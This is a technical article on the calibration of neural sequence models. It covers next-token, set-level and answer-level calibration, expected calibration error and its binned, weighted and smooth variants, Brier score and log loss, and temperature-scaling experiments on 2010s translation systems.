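# Calibration of Neural Sequence Models: Testing Probabilities for Tokens, Sets of Outputs and Whole Sequences

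## What it means for a sequence model to be calibrated

Neural sequence models, such as translation systems and the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks that assign probabilities to text. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen. Rain forecasts have been judged by this standard for decades. It is harder to apply to text because one sequence model gives probabilities for several kinds of event, and it can be calibrated for one kind but not for another.

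### From tokens to whole outputs

A token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model in their example gives "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

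To get the probability of a longer stretch of text, multiply. The first token has some probability, the second has a probability given the first, and so on to the end:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times\cdots\times P(w_T\mid w_1,\dots,w_{T-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Every factor also depends on the source sentence in translation, and on the user's prompt in a chatbot.

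The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, EOS, with which the model stops its output. *Machine Translation*, a chapter of the same textbook, has a toy model that can write only "yes", "ok" and EOS, and never more than two words. At the start, "ok" has probability 0.4. After "ok", a second "ok" has probability 0.7, and after "ok ok" the EOS token is certain. So the output "ok ok EOS" has probability 0.4 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.28. The same multiplication covers everything else the toy model can produce:

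| Output | Multiplication | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| EOS | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| yes EOS | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| yes yes EOS | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.0 | 0.20 |
| yes ok EOS | 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.15 |
| ok EOS | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |
| ok yes EOS | 0.4 × 0.2 × 1.0 | 0.08 |
| ok ok EOS | 0.4 × 0.7 × 1.0 | 0.28 |

The seven probabilities add up to 1. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that this is true only if the model is certain to stop eventually. Otherwise, some of the probability goes to texts that never end.

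Real models have vocabularies of around 50,000 tokens, which by Aboulalaâ's count allows roughly 10^470 different texts of a hundred tokens. Even a fairly predictable text of that length, with each token at 0.45, has a probability of only about 2 × 10^-35. Nobody can check such a small probability by counting how often the text appears, so practical tests have to look at things like single tokens, large sets of outputs, or averages over many texts.

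### Generating and training

Turning probabilities into text is a separate step. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws EOS. The toy model would then write "ok ok" 28% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. In the toy model it picks "yes" (0.5) and then "yes" again (0.4), which gives an output with probability 0.20, lower than the 0.28 of "ok ok". Beam search keeps the best few partial outputs at each step. If it kept two, it would keep "ok" as well as "yes" and would find "ok ok". Translation systems generally use beam search, while chatbots use sampling.

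Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27, nearly level with the rest. If "all" follows in 44% of such cases, the model's probability is right at temperature 1 and too high at 0.5, although the network itself is unchanged. A calibration result therefore applies only to a model at the settings used in the test.

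Developers train these models on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the same example, the loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.82 if "all" comes next and 2.53 if "that" does. Training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always predicts from the true preceding text, even where its own prediction would have been different.

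Training on text prediction alone yields a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into instruction tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Translation research also relies heavily on BLEU, a quality score that counts the words and short runs of words a system's output shares with a human translation and penalizes output that is too short. BLEU is calculated from the finished text alone and does not use the model's probabilities.

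### Forecasts and frequencies

Rain either falls or it doesn't, so what separates a forecast of 0.6 from a forecast of 0.9? Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, answers that the difference shows only over many forecasts. Of 100 events with forecast 0.6, roughly 60 should occur, and of 100 with forecast 0.9, roughly 90. In symbols, a forecaster is calibrated if

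$$P(\text{event happens}\mid \text{forecast}=q)=q$$

for every value q that the forecaster uses.

Höltgen starts from a looser condition, that the forecasts over some chosen collection of events should add up to the number of those events that happen. The usual definition applies this condition separately to each group of equal forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.9 probability of rain on ten days and 0.1 on ten others, and it rains on five days in each group. The forecasts add up to 10 and it rained on 10 days, so they meet the looser condition over all twenty days. But they fail the usual definition, because it rained on only half of the days with a forecast of 0.9. Tests of language models also differ in which predictions they pool before comparing them with what happened.

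Below, "calibration" means that a model's probabilities match observed frequencies, but the language-model literature also uses the word in other senses. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* applies it to training that makes a model's likelihoods rank its outputs by quality. A model could rank its outputs perfectly and still assign a probability of 0.9 to things that happen half the time. Other researchers use "calibrate" to mean correcting a bias that the prompt introduces, such as a preference for answer "A" whatever the question.

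### Naming the event

A rain forecast comes with its event attached. A sequence model's probabilities can be about at least four different things:

| What the probability is about | What the model supplies | What testers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| This token comes next | The token's probability given the preceding text | How often the token does come next in real text |
| The output falls in this set | The total probability of all outputs in the set | The share of real outputs that fall in the set |
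| The text continues with this much surprise | The model's average log loss on text it generates | Its average log loss on human text |
| The answer is correct | The probability of the answer, with its different wordings added together | How often the answer is right |

The second row is set-level calibration, the third entropy calibration and the fourth semantic calibration. The third row differs from the others because it concerns an average amount rather than whether something happens. The same reasoning still applies, since the model's probabilities imply a certain level of surprise per token, and we can check whether human text matches it.

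The toy model could be right about a set of outputs but wrong about each output in it. It gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.20 and "ok ok" 0.28, so the set of outputs that repeat a word has probability 0.48. Suppose that 28% of real outputs are "yes yes" and 20% are "ok ok". The set then makes up 48% of real outputs, which matches the model's probability, but the probability of each member is off by 0.08.

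The gap between the first row and the last is wider. Take the words "Lightning never strikes the same place", which in English text are nearly always followed by "twice". Suppose "twice" follows in 95% of cases and the model gives it probability 0.95. That is a perfect forecast of the next token, but the completed sentence is false, since lightning strikes tall buildings repeatedly. Anyone who reads the 0.95 as confidence that the statement is true will be misled, as they will be by every other falsehood that writers often repeat. A high probability measures agreement with the body of text, which may be wrong. Aboulalaâ makes the general point that calibration for "this token comes next" entails nothing about "this assertion is true".

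Calibration on the next token does not logically imply calibration on whether an answer is correct, but in practice models often have both. If the test text is a multiple-choice exam with its answer key, the next token is the correct letter, so the probability that a letter comes next is also the probability that it is the right answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that models' probabilities for the answer letter are often calibrated. Open questions are harder because different token sequences can express the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token's probability is the probability of that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models surprisingly well calibrated on these questions too, although this does not follow from the definitions.

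### Calibrated and nearly useless

Calibration also differs from accuracy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) observes that a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day of the year may well be calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. But because the forecast is always the same, it doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

A language model that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 at every position, and 5% of the time "the" does come next. The same holds for every other token. Sampling from this model produces mostly common words in random order.

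A tester could still find miscalibration in this model by pooling the predictions differently, for example by taking only positions directly after the word "the". The model still gives "the" a probability of 0.05 there, while real writers almost never write it twice in a row. Agreement over all positions together can hide large disagreements within particular contexts, so a calibration figure means little unless the reader knows which predictions were averaged.

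The frequency-only model lacks what forecasting theory calls refinement, or sharpness. *Calibeating* (2022) measures calibration and refinement separately. The calibration score is the average squared distance between each forecast and the frequency of the event on days with that forecast. The refinement score is the average squared distance between each day's outcome and the average outcome on days with the same forecast. Lower is better for both. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 0.5 and one who says 0 or 1 and is always right both have a calibration score of 0, but the first has a refinement score of 0.25 and the second has 0.

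Calibration can also change while accuracy stays the same. Changing the temperature never changes which token has the highest probability, so the model's top guess is right exactly as often as before. But it does change the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to that guess. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy, would therefore change.

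### Training on true text, generating from its own

With teacher forcing, the model learns to continue text that people wrote. In use, it has to continue its own output, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. *SOAR* (2026) traces the idea to 2015 work by Bengio and colleagues. As a partial remedy, they proposed occasionally replacing a true token with the model's own prediction during training.

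Errors can build up along a generation in two ways. The first is simple addition. Aboulalaâ shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the model's distribution over whole texts and that of the data equals the sum of the average divergences at each token. Errors too small to notice at one position can therefore add up to a large one over a thousand tokens, even if every prefix is text from the data.

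The second way is that one bad token spoils the context for the tokens after it. Aboulalaâ supposes that 3% of the probability at each step sits on implausible tokens. The chance of sampling at least one of them passes one half after 23 tokens, and the chance of avoiding them all over 500 tokens is about one in four million. Once the model conditions on such a token, the context no longer resembles anything from training. The 3% is a pessimistic illustration, since human writers use improbable words too, but this compounding explains why most deployed systems cut off the least likely tokens before sampling.

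*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) separates the two effects in an experiment with a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one on images and text. It measures the error at each token as the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions and sums these errors along the output, once conditioning on true text and once on the smaller model's own output. The sum was larger in the second case, and the difference widened as the outputs grew longer. The experiment compares the smaller model only with the larger one, so the result does not show how well either matches human text.

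It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary text models. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports that a model of speech audio scored considerably worse on every quality measure when it continued from its own tokens instead of the true ones, but it also cites experimental evidence that such errors may have no significant effect on language models for text. A calibration test under teacher forcing covers only prefixes that people wrote. A model can be well calibrated on those and still be miscalibrated on prefixes it generated itself, so testers also need to check its calibration while it generates.

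## Measuring the calibration of single tokens

To test next-token probabilities, researchers run a model over human-written text with teacher forcing. At each position, they record the probability of the model's top token and whether that token came next. They then summarize these records in a plot or a single number. The several ways of doing this can give completely different results for the same model.

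### A reliability diagram from ten predictions

Suppose the list has ten entries:

| Confidence | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

No confidence appears twice, so we can't ask how often forecasts of exactly 0.42 come true. The usual way around this is to group similar forecasts into bins. Bins 0.2 wide give:

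| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions (vertical axis) against the average confidence (horizontal axis), with one point or bar per bin. For a perfectly calibrated model, all the points lie on the diagonal. Here the model was underconfident in the lowest bin, which lies above the diagonal, and overconfident in the other two, which lie below it. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) mistakenly reverses these two directions. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the method back to tables that meteorologists were drawing up by 1920.

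Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here M is the number of bins, N is the number of predictions, and n_m, acc_m and conf_m are the number of predictions, the fraction correct and the average confidence in bin m. For the ten predictions, ECE is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.20, which papers often report as 20%. The absolute value discards the direction of each gap, so ECE alone can't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

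### What is different about tokens

ECE comes from ordinary classification, where a model sorts inputs into perhaps ten or a thousand classes and users care mainly about its top choice. For a language model, each token in the vocabulary is a class, and *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts typical vocabularies in the hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Top-token ECE also leaves out the probabilities of every token except the most likely one, and errors in those probabilities affect the generated text. If the top token has probability 0.6, then 40% of samples at that position will be some other token. Beam search depends on the lower probabilities too.

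Classwise ECE, an obvious extension, computes a separate ECE for every token in the vocabulary and averages the results. This requires enough examples of each token, which text doesn't supply. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared between one and ten times. Three occurrences of a token are too few to estimate how often a forecast of 0.3 for it comes true.

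Uneven class frequencies can make averages misleading even when there are few classes. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (Reich, Mueller and Andrews, 2020) tested models that label the names of people, places and organizations in text, where most words are not names. For single models on English text, the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, explained further below) was 6.4% over the positive cases and 0.31% over the negative ones. An average over all cases would be close to 0.31%. The paper therefore kept only the 2N most confident predictions for each type of name, where N is the number of words that truly have that type, and calculated ECE on those.

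### Weighted ECE and Full-ECE

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, wanted a measure of the whole distribution because beam search uses more than the top token. Write p_i(v) for the probability of token v at position i, y_i for the token that really came next, and 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Top-token ECE is then

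$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{i:\,p_i(\hat v_i)\in I_m}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[\hat v_i=y_i]-p_i(\hat v_i)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

where v̂_i is the top token and I_m is the range of probabilities that bin m covers. Kumar and Sarawagi's weighted ECE sums over every token at every position, and multiplies each difference by the token's own probability:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{(i,v):\,p_i(v)\in I_m}p_i(v)\bigl(\mathbf{1}[v=y_i]-p_i(v)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

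The reasoning is that a model which samples its output will pick token v with probability p_i(v), so an error on v matters in that proportion. Full-ECE, as Liu and colleagues calculate it, is the same formula without the weight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{(i,v):\,p_i(v)\in I_m}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[v=y_i]-p_i(v)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

A small example separates the measures. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and ten positions at which the model always gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In the real text A comes next once, B four times and C five times. The model is right about C, but its probabilities for A and B should be 0.1 and 0.4. With bins narrow enough to keep the three forecasts apart, the measures come out like this:

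| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token ECE | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted ECE | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.12 + 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Classwise ECE | (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 | 0.20 |
| Full-ECE | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 | 0.60 |

Top-token ECE shows perfect calibration because C is always the top token. The other three measures detect the swap between A and B. Their values aren't comparable, since Full-ECE can reach 2.

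Kumar and Sarawagi illustrate weighted ECE with an example that doesn't show the advantage they claim. They take a single position where the first of three tokens is correct, and compare the forecast [0.4, 0.1, 0.5] with [0.0, 0.5, 0.5]. The first is clearly better, and they print a weighted ECE of 0.42 for it against 0.50 for the second. But the terms for the first are 0.24, 0.01 and 0.25, which add up to 0.50, so the two forecasts tie. A single position is also a poor test, because it gives no frequency to compare with the probabilities. The ten-position example shows that the formula itself is sound.

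They also warn against treating every vocabulary entry at every position as a separate prediction and computing ordinary ECE over all of them. They call this incorrect and uninformative but don't explain why. One reason is that the gaps at one position can't add up to more than 2, even if the model is certain of the wrong token. Over a vocabulary of 100,000, that is an average of at most 0.00002 per entry, so even the worst possible model would have an ECE close to zero.

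Full-ECE gives every entry equal weight, but it avoids the dilution because it divides by the number of positions, not the number of entries. However, errors can still cancel within a bin. At most nine tokens at any position can have a probability above 0.1, so with ten equal bins and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at least 99,991 entries per position land in the lowest bin, where an excess on one token cancels a shortfall on another. The same happens in the three-token example if the bins are wide. If the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.1 share a bin, the errors on A and B cancel exactly, and Full-ECE drops from 0.60 to 0, while weighted ECE drops only to 0.09. On a real vocabulary, Full-ECE therefore mostly measures whether unlikely tokens *as a group* turn up as often as they should.

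The definition in the Full-ECE paper also doesn't match the formula it uses. The definition concerns how often a token sampled from the model's distribution is correct, given its probability. Sampling picks likely tokens more often, so with narrow bins this definition leads to weighted ECE, which is 0.15 in the example. The formula counts all entries equally and gives 0.60. For a model that generates by sampling, weighted ECE is closer to what Liu and colleagues set out to measure. However, it gives little weight to errors on tokens whose predicted probability is far too low. If the model gives a token 0.001 and the token comes next 5% of the time, the weight of 0.001 nearly erases the error. Weighted ECE can then detect the problem only through the tokens that got too much probability instead.

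Liu and colleagues report two experiments. In one, they calculated Full-ECE and classwise ECE with seven different numbers of bins, from 5 to 500, for two GPT-style models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Full-ECE varied much less:

| Relative standard deviation across bin numbers | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classwise ECE | 40.93% | 44.90% |
| Full-ECE | 7.56% | 8.36% |

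In the other, they followed Baichuan-2 7B, an open Chinese language model, through its training and found that Full-ECE (with ten bins) fell steadily.

The first result is a practical advantage over classwise ECE, although a stable measure can still miss errors, and the paper doesn't compare Full-ECE with weighted ECE. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues argue that a good measure of calibration should improve as the model becomes more capable. That is a strange requirement, since even the frequency-only model described earlier would score a perfect 0 on Full-ECE. The falling curve suggests that this particular model became better calibrated as it trained, but it doesn't establish that Full-ECE is the right way to measure calibration.

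For translation, Reich and colleagues chose something in between, reporting ECE for the top token and for the top five. The choice affects which model looks better calibrated. On English-to-German translation, models trained with label smoothing (a technique that discourages extreme probabilities) had a lower top-token ECE than models trained without it, 3.47% against 3.70%, but a higher top-five ECE, 1.30% against 1.15%. The top-five figures are also all lower than the top-token figures. This is probably dilution again, since the second to fifth choices mostly have small probabilities, which leave little room for large gaps.

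### The trouble with bins

All of these measures depend on how the tester draws the bins. With the ten predictions from the start of this section, one can get almost any answer:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin for everything | 0 |
| Two bins of equal width (below and above 0.5) | 0.02 |
| Bins 0.2 wide | 0.20 |
| Two bins with five predictions each | 0.27 |
| Bins 0.01 wide, so each prediction is alone | 0.42 |

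Ten predictions are far too few for a real test, but they make two problems easy to see. One is that wide bins let errors cancel. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a model whose confidence is 0.45 half the time and 0.55 the other half, and which is right in 5% of the first cases and 95% of the second. Every forecast is off by 0.40. But if both values fall into a bin running from one third to two thirds, the average confidence and the share of correct predictions are both 0.50, so the binned ECE is 0. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can hide error in this way but never add any.

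Limited data push the estimate in the opposite direction. If a perfectly calibrated model has 100 predictions in a bin, all at 0.5, around 50 will be right, but seldom exactly 50, and the typical gap between accuracy and 0.5 is about 0.04. Because ECE takes absolute values, a chance surplus in one bin can't offset a chance deficit in another, so the model gets an ECE of about 0.04 despite being perfectly calibrated. With 10,000 predictions in the bin, the figure would be 0.004. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the squared version of ECE has a similar bias, which becomes negligible only if the number of bins is small compared with the number of predictions.

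So the best number of bins is somewhere in the middle, but it varies with the sample size, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations based on the outputs of image classifiers. In the same simulations, bins with equal numbers of predictions usually gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived upper limits on the bias for both types of bin, and from these the number of bins that minimizes it.

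The case for equal-count bins seems strong for tokens. Much of any text is close to predictable, so many of a good model's confidences are near 1, and equal-width bins put a large share of the predictions into the top bin while leaving few in others. Equal-count bins spread the predictions evenly but become very wide where predictions are rare. Reich and colleagues used equal counts, while Kumar and Sarawagi and the Full-ECE paper used equal widths, which is one reason not to compare their figures directly. Token tests usually have plenty of positions, so sampling noise matters most when a tester splits the data, for example to look at EOS alone.

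### Measures without bins

Computing the exact ECE without bins doesn't solve the problem. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain why with two equally common inputs, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. A model that predicts 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If its forecasts change to 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, each is off by 0.499, so the ECE is 0.499. A change of 0.001 in the forecasts, which could come from numerical rounding, is enough to cause this jump. Binning is also unstable here, because an even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5 and separates the two forecasts, while an odd number keeps them together.

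We want a measure that treats the two models as nearly the same. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a standard for this, the distance from calibration, which is how far the forecasts must move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. For the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501, this distance is at most 0.001.

Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE stays close to this distance and still comes with a diagram. For each prediction, take the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Then spread that difference over nearby probabilities with a bell curve of width σ, so that errors at similar forecasts can offset each other and errors at distant ones can't. Finally, add up the absolute value of what is left:

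$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,f_i)\,(y_i-f_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

Here f_i is the forecast, y_i is the outcome, and K_σ is the bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that all its weight stays within that range.

The user has to choose a bin width but not σ. The result never grows as σ increases, so it equals σ at exactly one width. Błasiok and Nakkiran use that width, which a computer finds quickly by trial and error. They prove that, with this choice, smooth ECE is at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. For the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501, smooth ECE is roughly 0.02, compared with an exact ECE of 0.499.

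Smooth ECE isn't needed when a forecaster uses only a few round values, because a separate bin for each value works well. This is true of the Finnish rain forecasts that Błasiok and Nakkiran use as one of their demonstrations, which are all multiples of 10%. They also developed the method for yes-or-no outcomes. For tokens, this means asking whether the top token was right, so smooth ECE fixes the binning problem but still leaves out the rest of the distribution. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure also called smooth ECE, which has a fixed width of 0.01, and a third measure called "smooth calibration error". Nakkiran and colleagues use the Błasiok and Nakkiran measure for their tests on whole answers.

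*V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins in a different way. ECE equals the average of outcome minus forecast, with the sign flipped wherever the model is overconfident. Estimating it therefore requires knowing only whether the true frequency lies above or below each forecast. V-ECE fits a correction to the model's probabilities and takes the signs from that. The correction can get the size of every error wrong without harming the estimate, as long as the signs are right. A wrong sign harms the estimate in proportion to how miscalibrated the model is at that point, so wrong signs on nearly calibrated forecasts have little effect.

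### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need neither bins nor smoothing, and they take in the whole distribution. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast for each token and what happened (1 for the token that came next, 0 for the others), and averages this over positions:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\bigl(p_i(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=y_i]\bigr)^2$$

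With the Brier score, as with log loss, a forecaster who knows the true frequencies gets the best average score by stating them. Both scores also work on the single-position example where weighted ECE failed. When the first token is correct, the forecast [0.4, 0.1, 0.5] has a Brier score of 0.62 and a log loss of 0.92, while [0.0, 0.5, 0.5] has a Brier score of 1.50 and an infinite log loss.

However, the Brier score and log loss both mix calibration with sharpness. In the ten-position example with tokens A, B and C, the Brier score is 0.76. If the model had stated the true frequencies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, it would still have scored 0.58, because a fixed forecast gives the same probabilities at every position, whichever token comes next. Only the remaining 0.18 is due to miscalibration. Similarly, 0.94 of the log loss is unavoidable with a fixed forecast, and the other 0.42 comes from the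 wrong probabilities.

This split is easy here because we know the frequencies and the model only ever makes one forecast. For a real model on real text, the score gives only the total. Gopalan and Hu point out that a large squared loss doesn't show whether the outcomes are truly random or follow a pattern too complex for the model. A log loss of 2.5 per token might come from a well-calibrated model on unpredictable text or from a badly calibrated one on easy text. A model can also have a lower loss than another despite being worse calibrated, because it is better at predicting.

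Testers therefore need a calibration measure as well as a loss. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues for showing both in one plot that combines a reliability curve with a display of sharpness. In its experiments on correcting image classifiers' probabilities, smooth ECE plots made it hard to choose between two of the correction methods because the trade-off involved sharpness, which those plots don't show.

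## Token calibration in translation models

In 2019, Kumar and Sarawagi used weighted ECE to test six translation systems that were then close to the state of the art. The systems are now obsolete, but the researchers also looked for the causes of miscalibration, tried a repair and examined whether better probabilities lead to better translations.

### Six systems from the 2010s

Kumar and Sarawagi ran six translation systems over test sets with teacher forcing. Five were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Two of these translated English to German, two German to English and one English to Vietnamese. The sixth system, for English–German, was a Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models.

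Weighted ECE ranged from 2.9% for the Transformer to 9.8% for the English–Vietnamese system. In the top bin of the English–Vietnamese system, average confidence was 0.98 but only 82% of the predictions were right. All five recurrent systems were overconfident, while the Transformer was slightly underconfident.

These errors surprised Kumar and Sarawagi because teacher forcing makes the test resemble training, and the average log loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) had already reported overconfidence in image classifiers and attributed it to overfitting. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Kumar and Sarawagi looked for further causes specific to translation.

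### Where the probabilities went wrong

The EOS token was far worse calibrated than other tokens. When one of the English–German systems predicted EOS with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the human translation continued past that point. The recurrent systems gave EOS too much probability, while the Transformer gave it too little. Kumar and Sarawagi suspected that the models had no reliable signal of how much of the source sentence they had already translated.

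Their second suspected cause of miscalibration was attention, the mechanism that weights the source words at each step. The network averages the source words by these weights, so later layers receive the average but not how widely the weights were spread. If the spread reflects real uncertainty, the output probabilities may not account for it. In the English–Vietnamese system, weighted ECE was 13.0% at positions with widely spread attention and 9.0% elsewhere. Three other systems showed smaller differences in the same direction, but one German–English system showed the reverse, with 2.3% at positions with widely spread attention and 3.8% elsewhere. That system showed the expected pattern only among predictions with a probability above 0.8, and the paper doesn't report results for this subset in any other system.

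Later evidence doesn't help the attention theory much. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested which internal signals pick out the tokens that human editors and annotators considered wrong. They used average precision, which is high if a signal ranks wrong tokens above right ones:

| Signal | mBART-50 | NLLB | Aya23 |
|---|---|---|---|
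| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Average spread of attention | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Log loss of the chosen token | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Attention was barely better than chance at finding errors in all three translation models. This is indirect evidence about calibration, since a signal that is poor at finding errors could still show where the probabilities are miscalibrated.

Kumar and Sarawagi also compared likely tokens (the head of the distribution) with unlikely ones (the tail). The recurrent systems they plotted gave the head too much probability and the tail too little, and the Transformer did the reverse. This pattern describes the problem more than it explains it, because the probabilities at each position add up to 1 and any excess in the head has to come out of the tail.

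### How a wrong probability misleads beam search

In an ordinary classifier, miscalibration leaves the top choice alone. In translation it can change the output, because beam search multiplies probabilities from different positions. Kumar and Sarawagi give an example in which the correct translation is "That's awesome". The model's probabilities are right for the second word but not for the first:

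| Output | Model's probability | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| It's ok | 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 | 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273 |
| That's awesome | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.360 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.420 |

Greedy decoding starts with "That's" and gets the translation right. A beam of two also keeps "It's", and it returns the wrong answer because "It's ok" has a slightly higher total. With calibrated probabilities, the wider beam would have been right too. Miscalibration could therefore explain the well-known puzzle that translations often get worse when the search becomes more thorough.

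However, the model in the example is underconfident about its top first word, while five of the six real systems were overconfident. If the model had given "That's" 0.8 and "It's" 0.2, the wider beam would have caused no error. The example shows that miscalibration can cause the problem, but not that overconfidence caused it in those five systems.

### One temperature or many

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective for classifiers. It applies one temperature T to all the network's raw scores z:

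$$p_T(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

An overconfident model needs a T above 1. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out. (Kumar and Sarawagi write that they maximize this loss, which must be a slip.)

One temperature can't fix errors that differ from place to place. In the "That's awesome" example, a T of about 0.48 would change the first word's probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to the correct 0.7 and 0.3. But it would also distort the second word's probabilities, which were already correct.

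Kumar and Sarawagi therefore let the temperature vary with the context and the token, in two steps. They start with EOS. Let c be coverage, the share of source tokens that have received a total attention of more than 0.35 so far. The method adds a correction to the log probability of EOS:

$$\log\sigma\bigl(w_1(c-w_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

It learns w₁ and w₂ from data. If they were 10 and 0.8, for example, the correction would multiply the score for EOS by 0.05 at a coverage of 0.5 and by 0.88 at full coverage, making the model much less likely to stop halfway through a sentence.

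The other step multiplies each token's corrected log probability by an inverse temperature, then rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. Two tiny neural networks compute the inverse temperature, one from the spread of attention and the other from the token's own log probability. Since tokens at the same position can get different temperatures, this method can change how they rank by probability, which a single temperature never does.

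The EOS correction can only lower the score for EOS, because the logarithm of σ is always negative. This suits the recurrent systems, but the Transformer already gave EOS too little probability, so any improvement for that model had to come from the temperatures.

The results on the test sets were:

| System | ECE: original | ECE: one temperature | ECE: variable | BLEU: original | BLEU: one temperature | BLEU: variable |
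|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| English–German, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| German–English, GNMT design | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| German–English, standard design | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 29.0 |
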